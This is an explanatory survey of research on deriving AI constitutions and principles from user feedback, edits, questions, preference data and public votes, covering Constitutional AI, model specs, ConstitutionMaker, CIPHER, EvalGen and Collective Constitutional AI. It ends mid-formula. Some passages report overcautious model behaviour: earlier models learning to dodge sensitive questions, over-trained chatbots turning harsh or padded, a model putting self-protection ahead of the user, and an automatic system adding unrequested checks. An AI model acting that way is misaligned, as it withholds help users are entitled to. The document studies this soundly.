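# Deriving a model's principles from user feedback or from existing preference data

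## What a constitution is and where its principles can come from

A constitution is a list of plain-language principles for how a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, should behave. Each principle is a single rule, such as "do not use offensive language" or "ask for the user's interests before giving an itinerary". Developers have mostly written these lists themselves, but over the past few years researchers have also tried to derive them from the judgments of people who use and rate the models. One way is to collect new feedback as people react to a model's answers and turn it into rules. The other is to take people's past choices between answers, which companies and researchers recorded to train or rank models, and work out rules that would explain those choices.

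A list of principles has no effect until someone uses it. It can go in the prompt, the text a model receives before the conversation starts. This takes little effort and is easy to undo, since a principle deleted from the prompt is absent from the next conversation. In training, a model can criticise its own answers using the principles, rewrite those answers, and learn from the rewrites. A model can also act as a judge, reading the principles and two answers and picking the answer that fits better.

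### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic combined critique and judging in one training method. They wanted to train a chatbot to turn down harmful requests, without using any human labels of harmfulness.

The researchers started with a model that followed instructions helpfully, including harmful ones, and gave it prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then added a fixed request to identify what was harmful, unethical or illegal in the answer, and the model replied that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When a second request asked for a rewrite, the model produced a refusal with a reason. At this stage, a principle is a pair of such requests, one for the critique and one for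 the revision. The team wrote 16 of these pairs, drew one at random at each step, and produced four successive revisions for each of 182,831 prompts. They then trained a fresh model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

The next stage modifies an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, a person called an annotator sees a prompt and two answers and chooses one. The prompt, both answers and the choice make up a preference pair, and a collection of these pairs is a preference dataset. Developers use the dataset to train a reward model, which Bai and colleagues call a preference model. It gives a numerical score to a single answer to a prompt, and training adjusts it until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. The chatbot then answers many prompts, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

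Constitutional AI keeps this machinery but, for harmlessness, puts a judge model in the annotator's place. The judge model reads the conversation, one principle and the two answers, which carry the labels A and B. One of the principles asks which answer is less harmful and recommends the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be likelier to give. Instead of recording only the winning letter, the researchers took the probability that the judge model assigned to each letter and computed

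$$\text{label for A} = \frac{P(A)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

If the judge model assigns a probability of 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B, the label for A is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. These graded labels worked much better than labels of only 0 or 1. When the judge model reasoned step by step before answering, it was nearly certain every time, so the team had to limit its labels to between 0.4 and 0.6 to keep the trained chatbot from giving extreme answers.

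The team trained the reward model on 182,831 of these machine-made comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so the constitution replaced human annotators only for judging harmlessness.

Crowdworkers who compared the finished models in conversation found the new one less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness labels, and it was almost never evasive. The test somewhat favored the new model, though, because the crowdworkers had instructions to prefer an answer that engaged with the question over one that dodged it if both were equally harmless. The annotators who produced the older labels had no such instruction, and Bai and colleagues think the older models learned to dodge questions from those annotators' choices. Anyone deriving principles from the older labels would probably find something like "decline to answer sensitive questions", and could easily mistake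 an effect of the instructions for a value the annotators held.

Too much training with the new method made the chatbot harsh, or made it pad its replies with stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The team rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and thought the behaviour improved, but they report this only as an impression.

That repair was possible because a judge model works from written principles, which a developer who dislikes its verdicts can read and change. A reward model's criteria lie in numerical weights, which a developer can't read and edit in the same way, and the labels behind it usually number in the tens of thousands, too many for anyone to summarise. However, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inverse Constitutional AI* that a constitution may be ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, which leaves the judge model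 room for interpretation. When a judge model agrees with people, the agreement may therefore come partly from the constitution and partly from what the model had already learned about people's tastes.

Bai and colleagues chose the 16 principles in a "fairly ad hoc and iterative way". They added that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop such principles in the future.

### Who writes the constitutions now

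Company staff still write the documents that govern the best-known models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* covers the company's general-access Claude models. Amanda Askell is its primary author, Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, and Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky made significant contributions. Several Claude models also contributed, and Anthropic sought comments from outside experts.

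Anthropic's previous constitution was a list of standalone principles. When Anthropic published the new one in January 2026, it said it had come to think a different approach was necessary. The new text gives reasons at length, because Anthropic thinks a model that understands why a rule exists will cope better with unforeseen situations. A few absolute prohibitions remain. Claude models use the text to write training conversations and to rank possible answers for later models, so much of the 2022 method survives.

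This change of format matters for derived principles, which are usually short rules with little explanation. Anthropic's example is a rule that the model must always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics. If training enforces this rule even when it doesn't help the person, the model may learn the much broader lesson that it is the kind of thing that puts protecting itself ahead of the user. Anthropic offers this as its present understanding of how training generalises. If this is right, a rule derived from one user's complaint is safer in a prompt, where someone can delete it, than trained into a model.

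OpenAI's counterpart to a constitution is called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and a broad group from different departments approves the final version. The public can comment through feedback forms and published criticism, and the company has deliberately sought what it calls democratic inputs. OpenAI attributes many changes to this feedback, but it decides which comments become text.

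OpenAI has recently given users more say over style. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version built around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. The revision also removed most of the detailed guidance on style. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI argues that style should follow each user's preferences, and that a user's comments and context are the evidence of those preferences. The commentator thezvi objects in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI treated passages such as "love humanity" as style and cut them back, although they were not about style.

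### One complaint, two routes

Suppose a woman tells a travel chatbot that she has four days in Lisbon, and it replies with an hour-by-hour itinerary, most of it museums. She does not like museums, and she is annoyed that it didn't ask what she likes.

On the first route, she complains to the chatbot. In an ordinary chat, her complaint would improve only the rest of that conversation, and she would have to repeat it in the next one. *ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that turns such a complaint into a principle and adds it to the chatbot's prompt. Her complaint might become "ask for the user's interests before giving an itinerary". She can read the principle and correct it if it isn't what she meant.

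On the second route, the user has no chance to explain her choice. The website shows her two answers, the itinerary and a shorter reply that asks what she enjoys, and she clicks on the shorter one. The company stores her question, both answers and the click. A year later, a researcher wants to know what rule would account for her choice, but nobody can ask her anymore. She may have wanted to be asked about her interests, preferred a short answer or a friendly tone, or disliked having to get up at seven for the itinerary. The record fits all of these explanations equally well.

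*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case in which guessing an annotator's reasons from their choice would go wrong. Someone typed a nonsense sentence about having a "flurk" in their "glooben", and both answers politely asked for clarification. The annotator chose the longer answer and wrote down reasons, which were about tone: the other answer had come across as a little snarky, and its request to rephrase "in English" as dismissive. Without those written reasons, the obvious inference would be that the annotator valued detail, because the chosen answer named the two words that needed explaining. Bell and colleagues picked this example to make a point, so it shows that such errors can happen but not how common they are.

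More data can rule out some of the wrong guesses. If people often choose the longer answer in other pairs, a general taste for brevity becomes a less plausible explanation of the Lisbon click. Findeis and colleagues' method, Inverse Constitutional AI, filters explanations this way. It uses a language model to propose explanations for individual choices, then keeps those that predict choices across the dataset. But if answers that open with a question are nearly always short too, a taste for such answers and a taste for brevity will predict the same choice on almost every pair, and more data of the same kind will not separate them.

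The first route has weaknesses too. The woman's rule is based on her annoyance with one chatbot, and another user might have wanted the itinerary straight away. Her explanation may also be incomplete, since she might have forgiven the missing question if the plan had been full of restaurants.

Both routes rely on people's reactions to what a model has just done. Bell and colleagues argue that such reactions will seldom reveal principles the model already follows, and will give too little weight to rules about rare but serious harms. For example, users don't comment when a travel chatbot keeps their address private. To learn about such concerns, researchers have to ask people what they want from AI in general, as in Collective Constitutional AI, where participants proposed principles and voted on them.

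### The data behind the evidence

Much of the research on these questions draws on four existing datasets. One is AlpacaEval, which belongs to a leaderboard for language models. The data relevant to extracting principles are 648 preference pairs, each judged by four annotators, which Findeis and colleagues treat as representative of general human preferences. Another is Chatbot Arena, which also ranks models, but uses crowdsourced choices between two models' answers. The same researchers used its data to infer individual users' preferences.

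PRISM contains a survey and a set of conversations. Participants from diverse demographic groups first filled in the survey, where they described in their own words the principles an AI should follow whatever its task. They then had conversations in which they gave their preferences among models' answers. Bell and colleagues used only the survey. In a typical reply, a participant asks for several things at once, such as a friendly tone, no vile or unethical answers, and a memory for what the user likes.

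HelpSteer2, the source of the flurk example, contains annotators' choices between answers and their written reasons for those choices. It is old data in that nobody using it today can go back to the annotators, but it includes the kind of explanation that the Lisbon click lacks.

That makes it harder to say what new feedback offers that old data cannot. New feedback takes somebody's time for every rule, while stored choices have already been collected and usually come from many more people. If old data lacked only the reasons behind people's choices, developers could ask annotators to write them down and keep them, as HelpSteer2 did. New feedback has to offer something more to justify the extra time, and that is probably the exchange itself. The woman planning her trip can answer a follow-up question, see what the chatbot does with her rule, and change her mind about it.

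## Turning reactions to a chatbot's answers into principles

Most people can tell at once whether they like a chatbot's answer, but many have trouble turning that reaction into a rule. Petridis and colleagues saw this in a one-hour study they ran before designing ConstitutionMaker's feedback features. The participants were two designers and six software engineers at a large technology company, all with some experience writing prompts. Each chose a chatbot to build, such as a chemistry tutor or a travel agent, and spent 25 minutes writing principles for it in an early version of the tool that gave no help with wording.

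Participants sometimes struggled to find anything to write because the chatbot's answers were passable and it was hard to imagine better ones. When they did dislike an answer, they had to say what was wrong with it and then write a rule that would prevent it. For example, it wasn't obvious how to turn the complaint that the chatbot hadn't introduced itself into a principle. Rules generally worked better when they stated both what should happen and when, such as telling the chatbot to introduce itself at the start of the conversation and explain what it can help with. Participants also wanted to test single principles at a particular point in a conversation, but the early version only let them restart the whole conversation.

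From this workshop and some follow-up sessions, the researchers collected 79 principles and sorted them into two types. Unconditional principles apply to every reply. They give the chatbot a personality ("Act grumpy all the time"), keep it on one subject, or fix the form of its answers ("Limit responses to 20 words"). Conditional principles apply only in certain circumstances, which may depend on:

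- the whole conversation, as in a rule to produce an itinerary once the chatbot has collected all the information it needs
- the user's latest message, as in a rule to recommend a different cuisine from the one the user ate last night
- what the chatbot is about to do, as in a rule to avoid bullet points when making suggestions

Some conditional principles take several replies to carry out. One participant wanted the chatbot in a role-playing game to put small obstacles in the player's way and never let a first attempt succeed. To follow this principle, the chatbot has to block the player's first attempt and let a later one succeed. Conditional principles are also easier to get wrong than a word limit, because the model must first work out whether they apply.

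### From a reaction to a rule

A user of ConstitutionMaker starts by naming a chatbot and describing what it is for. The tool builds a prompt from this description, the current list of principles and the conversation so far. At each turn it shows three candidate replies from the language model for the user to compare. The user can respond to each reply with kudos, a critique or a rewrite.

When the user clicks kudos, the tool sends the reply to the language model with a few worked examples and asks why the reply is good. The user picks one of three generated rationales or types their own. A second prompt uses that rationale and the conversation to produce a specific, conditional principle. Critique works the same way with negative rationales, and the tool then immediately generates new replies under the new principle. With rewrite, the user edits the reply, and the model describes how the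 two versions differ before proposing a principle. Petridis and colleagues found that principles captured the difference better with this intermediate step.

The new principle goes into the chatbot's prompt, and the user can still edit it. To test it, the user rewinds the conversation to an earlier point, which deletes everything that came later and produces a new set of replies.

One participant in the later user study was working on VacationBot, a holiday planner. When she told it she was planning a week in Japan, it immediately produced a seven-day itinerary. She clicked on critique and typed her own complaint: "This response is bad because it does not take into account the user's interests." The tool turned this into a rule that, when a user mentions a location, the chatbot should ask what interests them before giving an itinerary. She said the tool worded things a little better than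 she could.

The rule adds a condition and a remedy that were not in her complaint. The chatbot could also have considered her interests by offering several itineraries, or by giving one plan and adjusting it afterwards. The model picked one remedy, and she accepted it. The condition is also rather loose. If someone mentions Kyoto while asking about the weather, the chatbot might now ask them about temples and food. Rewinding is unlikely to reveal this problem, because it returns to the conversation that prompted the rule, and the problem would appear in a different one.

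### The user study

To test whether these features help, Petridis and colleagues recruited 14 professionals at a large technology company, including designers, engineers and data scientists, who had all written at least a few prompts before. Each participant spent 20 minutes writing principles with ConstitutionMaker and 20 minutes with a stripped-down version, which showed one reply at a time and left users to write their own principles. Both versions let users rewind. Participants used one tool for VacationBot and the other for FoodBot, a meal planner, and the researchers balanced the order of the tools and the pairing of tools with chatbots. They encouraged participants to aim for at least ten principles per chatbot, but to write only ones that would be useful to future users.

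Twelve of the 14 preferred the full tool. They wrote 6.78 principles per chatbot with it on average, against 4.42 with the baseline, a statistically significant difference (p < .001). They also rated both tools on a seven-point scale:

| Rating | ConstitutionMaker | Baseline | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules can effectively guide the chatbot | 5.79 | 4.00 | .007 |
| Easy to turn feedback into rules | 5.86 | 3.93 | .006 |
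| Quick and efficient | 5.86 | 3.64 | .004 |
| Mentally demanding (lower is better) | 3.00 | 5.21 | .002 |

All four differences were significant in Wilcoxon tests, which suit ranked answers from the same people, even after correction for multiple comparisons. The difference on a fifth rating, the diversity of the rules, was not significant (p = .06).

Because the baseline lacked both the extra replies and the help with feedback, the study can't separate their effects. The interviews suggest that both mattered. One participant had told VacationBot she was travelling with two young children, and later asked for hikes. Only one of the three replies mentioned that its hikes were good for young children, so she gave it kudos. She said that with a single reply she sometimes didn't know what she was missing.

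Of the 95 principles that participants wrote with ConstitutionMaker, 40 (42.1%) came from kudos, 28 (29.5%) from critique and 13 (13.6%) from rewriting, which participants found a bit cumbersome. They wrote the other 14 by hand. Participants commonly scanned the chatbot's three replies, found the one they liked best and praised it if it had a quality their principles didn't yet cover. With the baseline, they mostly wrote rules when something went wrong; one said, "If it's already doing the right thing it doesn't need a rule from me."

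Kudos therefore partly addresses Bell and colleagues' objection that reactions seldom reveal the principles a model already follows. But people probably notice a good quality mainly when some replies lack it. If all three replies had mentioned young children, the mother planning her hikes might have found nothing to praise.

### Rules that misfire

Participants using the baseline often wrote rules that were too vague. One told FoodBot to "Be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences" when they wanted it to ask about preferences and allergies before producing a meal plan. Such vague rules often didn't change the chatbot's replies, which frustrated participants.

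ConstitutionMaker's rules were sometimes too specific, although this happened less often. One participant asked VacationBot to help him choose between several destinations, and it responded with questions, though no rule required it to. He liked this and picked a generated rationale that praised the chatbot for asking about his budget. The resulting principle was "Ask the user their budget before providing vacation options." From then on, VacationBot asked only about budget, so the rule made its questioning worse.

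The principle from the hiking reply, by contrast, was much broader than the reaction behind it. The participant had liked a remark about young children, and ended up with a rule to consider any information the user had already provided. The broader rule is probably more useful, but a single click doesn't show how broad a rule should be. The budget rule and the hiking rule each came from kudos for one reply, and the language model had to guess how far each person's approval extended.

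Rules could also contradict each other. One participant using the baseline asked VacationBot for dog-friendly hotels, got three, and wrote a rule to provide at least ten recommendations. Later he wanted a decisive answer and wrote another rule to give only one. The chatbot then alternated between the two. Such conflicts occurred with both tools. Petridis and colleagues attribute them to participants giving feedback on one reply at a time while switching between the roles of user and designer. Another participant said he would rather go through a whole conversation as a user first and write the rules afterwards.

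The researchers suggest having a language model compare principles in pairs and flag conflicts. This would take little work for lists this short, since seven principles make only 21 pairs. Resolving a conflict is harder than finding it. A sensible fix here might be to offer many hotels while the user is browsing and one when the user asks for a decision, but somebody has to confirm that this is what he meant. For vague rules, the researchers suggest clarifying questions, such as what kind of follow-up questions the chatbot should ask.

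Some participants doubted that written rules were the best tool for everything. One would have preferred a slider for reply length. Another wanted to draw the conversation as a set of branches, because her rules applied to different parts of it and a list made it hard to see how they related.

### Whose rationale is it?

One participant asked FoodBot which of several pizzerias had the best thin crust, and it just named one. He disliked the answer but couldn't say why. He chose a suggested critique about the reply's failure to mention the other pizzerias, and the tool turned it into a rule about covering all the relevant items on a list. He later said the suggestions had given him "at least one of many potential reasons" for his dislike.

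Petridis and colleagues count this as a success because the tool helped him turn an intuition into a considered opinion. It may well have done so, but if the menu had instead offered the criticism that the answer gave no evidence, he might have picked that, and FoodBot would have had a different rule.

People used the suggestions much more often for praise than for criticism. Of the 40 principles from kudos, 37 began with a rationale from the menu, compared with only 8 of the 28 from critique. The counts fit two explanations. People may usually know why they are annoyed but not think about why they are pleased, so they take whatever explanation is on offer. Or the model may have been better at predicting what people liked.

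Research on other tasks gives some reason to worry. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes an experiment with 410 annotators, whose main task was to tag quotes from community discussions about Covid vaccines by theme. When annotators worked unaided, a majority of the five people reading each quote chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had proposed. When they could see GPT-4's tags, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the tags were displayed. One of these displays labelled the tags as coming from an AI. Seeing the suggestions made annotators more confident but no faster.

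The effect was large enough to change what someone might conclude from the data. Without suggestions, the annotators found only four quotes in which people based vaccine decisions on data, but with suggestions they found 19.

ConstitutionMaker differs from Schroeder and colleagues' study, where annotators were interpreting other people's words and saw suggestions before they had made up their minds. The man with the pizza question had already decided that he disliked the answer, so a suggestion could only shape his explanation. It may still affect the rule a good deal, since the tool writes the rule from that explanation. The gain in confidence also makes the ConstitutionMaker ratings harder to interpret, because people can feel that a tool has captured their thoughts when it has partly supplied them.

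Model-written arguments can also change the judgment itself. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated the plausibility of answers to commonsense questions. An argument for an answer raised its rating if the answer was wrong and implausible, but lowered it if the answer was right and highly plausible. If rationales don't always shift people's judgments toward the answers they support, their influence on a user's principles would be hard to correct afterwards.

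Asking people to type their own reasons would remove the menu's influence, but they might still be wrong about why they chose something. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain the choice. Four times per person, Wu secretly swapped the answers, so the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus, but then praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

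People don't invent every such explanation. Some that Wu collected still matched the original choice, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. The page also gave no side-by-side comparison, which made swaps harder to spot. Still, the study suggests that people can construct a reason on the spot when asked. A typed reason is probably better evidence than a selected one, because no model has narrowed the options first, but it isn't a direct record of what drove the choice.

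Who thought of the rationale matters little when someone is customising her own travel chatbot, because she can read the rule, see what it does and delete it if she doesn't like it. It matters much more if a company pools principles from thousands of users as evidence of what people want. If the same model suggests rationales to all of them, its suggestions could be mistaken for public agreement. Schroeder and colleagues saw a similar effect. All five annotators chose 8% of GPT-4's tags when working unaided, but 38% when the tags were already highlighted. A simple precaution would be to ask users for a few words of their own before showing them any suggestions, but Petridis and colleagues did not test this.

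Some systems don't involve the user in writing the principles. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) includes a prompt that has a language model read a user's question, the chatbot's answer and the user's follow-up comments, and then list rules for answering better. The prompt has no step for the user to confirm these rules.

### Outside judges and later tools

The ratings in the ConstitutionMaker study came from the people who had just written the rules. Nobody else compared the chatbots, and the researchers didn't count how often the chatbots followed their principles. As *C3AI* (2025) notes, they also didn't train a model on the principles to see whether that would change its behaviour. All the participants worked at a large technology company, and the study used a language model from 2023. Current models probably follow a short list of rules more reliably, but that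 would include bad rules, so a current VacationBot might be even more persistent in asking about budgets.

*Roleplay-doh* (Louie, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) uses the same three kinds of feedback to let experienced counsellors create simulated patients for novices to practise with. Twenty-five counsellors each compared a patient that worked only from a written description with one that also followed their principles. They rated the patient with principles 0.80 points higher for authenticity on a seven-point scale. Five other counsellors then judged transcripts of conversations with these patients, without knowing which version they were reading, and found a smaller improvement of 0.31 points.

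The smaller gain is still statistically significant, so other people also thought the principles improved the simulation. But the gain in the creators' ratings was more than twice as large, which suggests caution about ConstitutionMaker's figures. Some of the difference may reflect taste, since the judges and the creators paid attention to different principles. Louie and colleagues also compared using principles with using none, so they didn't test whether their tool produces better rules than people write by hand.

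In a pilot, 55 of 276 replies from GPT-4 (20%) failed to follow the principles properly or didn't fit the conversation. When a principle contained several demands, the model sometimes missed one. It also misapplied conditional principles. For example, a simulated patient who was supposed to hesitate when encouraged might hesitate when nobody had offered encouragement.

To fix this, the researchers had the model turn each principle into yes-or-no questions and add some of its own about whether the reply suited the conversation. The model then selected the questions that applied, checked its draft against them and rewrote the draft if it failed any. The researchers tested this on 40 turns, which they chose because they involved these errors. Counsellors judged that the checked reply followed the principles better in 35% of cases and the unchecked reply did in 5%, with ties in the rest. But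 following the principles more closely didn't always make a reply better. One counsellor ranked a reply third for following the principles but thought it felt the most realistic.

In *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) worked with 22 experts in mental health and law, who wrote rules together in small groups. When a group edited a chatbot's reply, the tool suggested a rule that would produce something closer to the edited version. The groups accepted every suggestion, and one expert said that even the imperfect ones gave them ideas for other rules. With the full tool, 51.9% of the rules were new relative to published ones such as OpenAI's Model Spec, compared with 18.2% with a simpler editor. But when experts from other groups rated how far they agreed with the finished sets of rules and how important the contents were, the ratings didn't differ significantly between the two tools.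 The full tool also had several other features, so the increase in new rules can't be attributed to the suggestions alone.

*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) presents a tool that would probably have caught the budget problem. Users collect test cases as they refine the instructions, and see the old and new outputs side by side, so they can tell how a change affects cases other than the one that prompted it. The tool also puts the rationale into words for users, supposedly so that they can concentrate on their judgments, but this again raises the worry about whose rationale it is.

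Petridis, Wedin and colleagues (2024), several of whom also created ConstitutionMaker, built *ConstitutionalExperts*, a system that learns and edits principles from labelled examples instead of live feedback. They report that it beat other automatic ways of improving prompts by 10.9% on F1, a standard measure of accuracy, across six datasets. This test is more objective than a questionnaire, but it covers tasks with known answers and doesn't show whether a principle based on a user's complaint is the one the user wanted.

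Google, where Petridis and colleagues worked, now offers an open-source library called Model Alignment that can turn criticism or edits into written guidelines and then update a prompt to follow them. It can also skip the guidelines and rewrite the prompt directly from the user's feedback. The "refine prompt" feature in Vertex AI Studio, Google's development platform, uses this direct method. The user can accept the new prompt or change the feedback and try again, but never gets a separate principle to inspect, even though Google says written guidelines can help with transparency.

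## Principles from edits, questions and public consultation

ConstitutionMaker's users had to interrupt a conversation to give feedback, and they rewrote responses less often than they gave any other kind of feedback. But people often rewrite a model's text in their ordinary work because they have to send the email or hand in the summary. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) uses these edits to infer what the user wants.

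Their method, CIPHER, works inside a writing assistant. After the user edits a draft, a language model compares the two versions and writes a short description of a preference that would explain the changes, such as "bullet points, brief". CIPHER stores this description with a numerical representation of the document. For each new document, it finds the most similar earlier ones, has the model merge their descriptions into one, and adds the result to the prompt for the draft. If the user then changes little or nothing, CIPHER stores the merged description, assuming it was right.

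CIPHER applies a stored preference wherever its search finds a similar document, so it can learn that a user writes informally to family and formally to colleagues even if she never mentions the difference. She can read and correct the preference, but the conditions for applying it aren't written down, unlike those in ConstitutionMaker's conditional rules.

Gao and colleagues measure success by how much editing the user still has to do. They count the smallest number of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the edited version. The total cost over $T$ documents is

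$$\text{cost} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} d(y_t, y'_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the draft for document $t$, $y'_t$ is the edited version, and $d$ is the number of token changes between them. A draft that the user leaves alone costs nothing.

In the main experiments, GPT-4 simulated a user with a hidden preference for each kind of document, such as brief bullet points for Wikipedia pages and playful storytelling for news articles. It first checked whether each draft satisfied the preference and edited only those that didn't, because it always changed something when the researchers asked it to edit directly. The assistant, also GPT-4, wasn't told where each document came from. It summarised 200 documents and wrote emails from 200 sets of notes. The table gives the total number of tokens the user edited, with CIPHER's best version for each task.

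| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all documents, updated continually | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Hidden preference supplied to the assistant | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER cut editing by just under a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. Using a single preference for all documents made summaries worse than using none, probably because a style that suited one kind of document was wrong for the other four.

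Less editing doesn't prove that CIPHER found the right preference. The researchers checked whether each learned description was closer to the correct hidden preference than to those for other kinds of documents. The version that saved the most editing on emails passed this check only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of the email preferences overlapped, so a description could reduce editing even if it was closer to the wrong one. The descriptions also included elements that weren't in the hidden preference. For film reviews, the hidden preference was for direct, concise answers to questions, but by round 199 the assistant had learned "Concise, Structured Q&A with Whimsical Clarity".

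In a small check, three people edited a mix of 20 summaries. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 76.7% of those from an assistant that knew the hidden preference. But they had been told to apply that preference rather than their own. Someone editing her own email might also correct a fact, or send a mediocre draft unedited because she is in a hurry. The measure also treats every token alike, so deleting an insult counts as a smaller edit than reformatting a list.

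### Questions from a model

An edit can't show what someone would want in a situation they haven't encountered. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 ask people directly. Each of the 388 participants worked on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept.

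Each participant had five minutes. Some answered yes-or-no questions from GPT-4, some answered open-ended ones, and some judged cases that it invented. Others instead wrote a short paragraph describing their preferences. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their judgments from the conversation or the paragraph.

Follow-up questions can help distinguish between possible explanations for a single choice. One participant thought it was ethical to steal bread to feed a starving child. GPT-4 then asked whether stealing would also be ethical for someone who could afford the bread but found the store closed, and the participant said no, because breaking in would damage the store. A travel chatbot could similarly ask the woman going to Lisbon whether she would have minded a long itinerary full of restaurants.

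The researchers scored each prediction by the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If it put the chance of "yes" at 0.8 and the person said no, the prediction scored 0.2. Questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten on a measure that also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions beat paragraphs on all three subjects, although the study had too few participants to confirm this for the moral question. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding.

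GPT-4 made its predictions from the whole conversation rather than from principles drawn from it. The results therefore show that questions can bring out useful information, but turning that information into a written rule would take another step, in which a model could again generalise too far.

For email addresses, predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. This may be noise, but some participants didn't follow their own stated rules. One, who probably hadn't thought of universities, wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu".

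Li and colleagues also checked whether talking to GPT-4 had changed people's opinions. Participants who had answered its questions judged the new cases much as the paragraph writers did. This is more reassuring than the result of Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, where showing people suggestions roughly doubled agreement with GPT-4's tags. One likely reason is that GPT-4 asked for opinions here instead of proposing them. But the comparison covers only people's verdicts, so choosing rationales from a menu could still influence the reasons they give.

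The researchers also tried replacing participants with characters played by GPT-4. The characters imitated people well on articles and email addresses but not on the ethics of stealing bread. Simulated users may therefore be adequate for testing whether a system can learn a user's preference for bullet points, as Gao and colleagues did, but poor evidence about moral principles.

### Criteria that change during grading

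The participant who accepted the ".edu" address revised a rule after seeing a case it got wrong. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) saw this happen repeatedly in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They gave nine industry practitioners EvalGen, a tool that helps developers check a language model's outputs. EvalGen suggests criteria in plain language, and the developer edits the list and grades some outputs with a thumbs up or down. For each criterion, EvalGen then selects an automatic check, either code or a prompt for a judge model, that agrees well with the grades.

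Most participants in Shankar and colleagues' study used EvalGen to check a model that picked out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and described each in a sentence. Participants had to state their criteria before they could grade the outputs, but they also discovered what their criteria were as they graded. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had first required everything the model picked out to be a proper noun, and had marked down any output with an exception. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another participant had to reconsider a ban on hashtags after noticing that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike", and said, "I think it's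 hard to know until you see it."

Such changes may mean that people have discovered what they cared about all along, or that they have lowered their standards to match what the model can do. The change from "all" to "most" could be either. If it was a lowered standard, a principle derived from those grades would preserve the weaknesses of GPT-3.5, which produced the outputs, long after better models had replaced it. The grades can also mislead. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with earlier grades.

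Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled if people had had more than 40 minutes, because the criteria changed in response to particular outputs, and new inputs keep producing new outputs. They compare this to courts, which keep refining their standards as cases arrive. The argument is reasonable, but they didn't test it with longer sessions, and nine experienced developers are a small and unusual group.

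Principles written before seeing any outputs are probably best treated as a draft. One participant who had started with criteria said the tool should force everyone to look at 20 examples first. Seeing examples first would help, but the two participants who graded first still refined their criteria afterwards.

Having people choose the criteria can still be worthwhile. The researchers compared EvalGen, using criteria they had picked themselves, with a fully automatic system. On product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, while the automatic system's nine caught 49%. Both wrongly rejected good outputs at the same rate. On summaries of medical conversations, the two systems caught equally many bad outputs, but EvalGen used three checks instead of five. The automatic system had added checks that nobody had asked for, such as one for a neutral tone.

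### Principles by vote

Public consultations often ask people about rules in the abstract. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes one that Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, and used to train a model. The organisers recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. They excluded people who hadn't recently read about or discussed generative AI, because pilots without this filter had attracted a lot of spam. The sample therefore represents Americans who already had some interest in the subject.

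Participants used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. The researchers first supplied 21 examples of suitable statements, seven of which drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements, along with demands that a constitution couldn't fulfil, such as that the AI should report illegal activity. This left 275. To choose among them, the researchers could have taken the statements with the most votes, but that would have let a large group overrule a smaller one. They instead used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis first sorts participants into groups who vote alike, and in this case it found two, one nearly twice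 the size of the other. The score for a statement $s$ is

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

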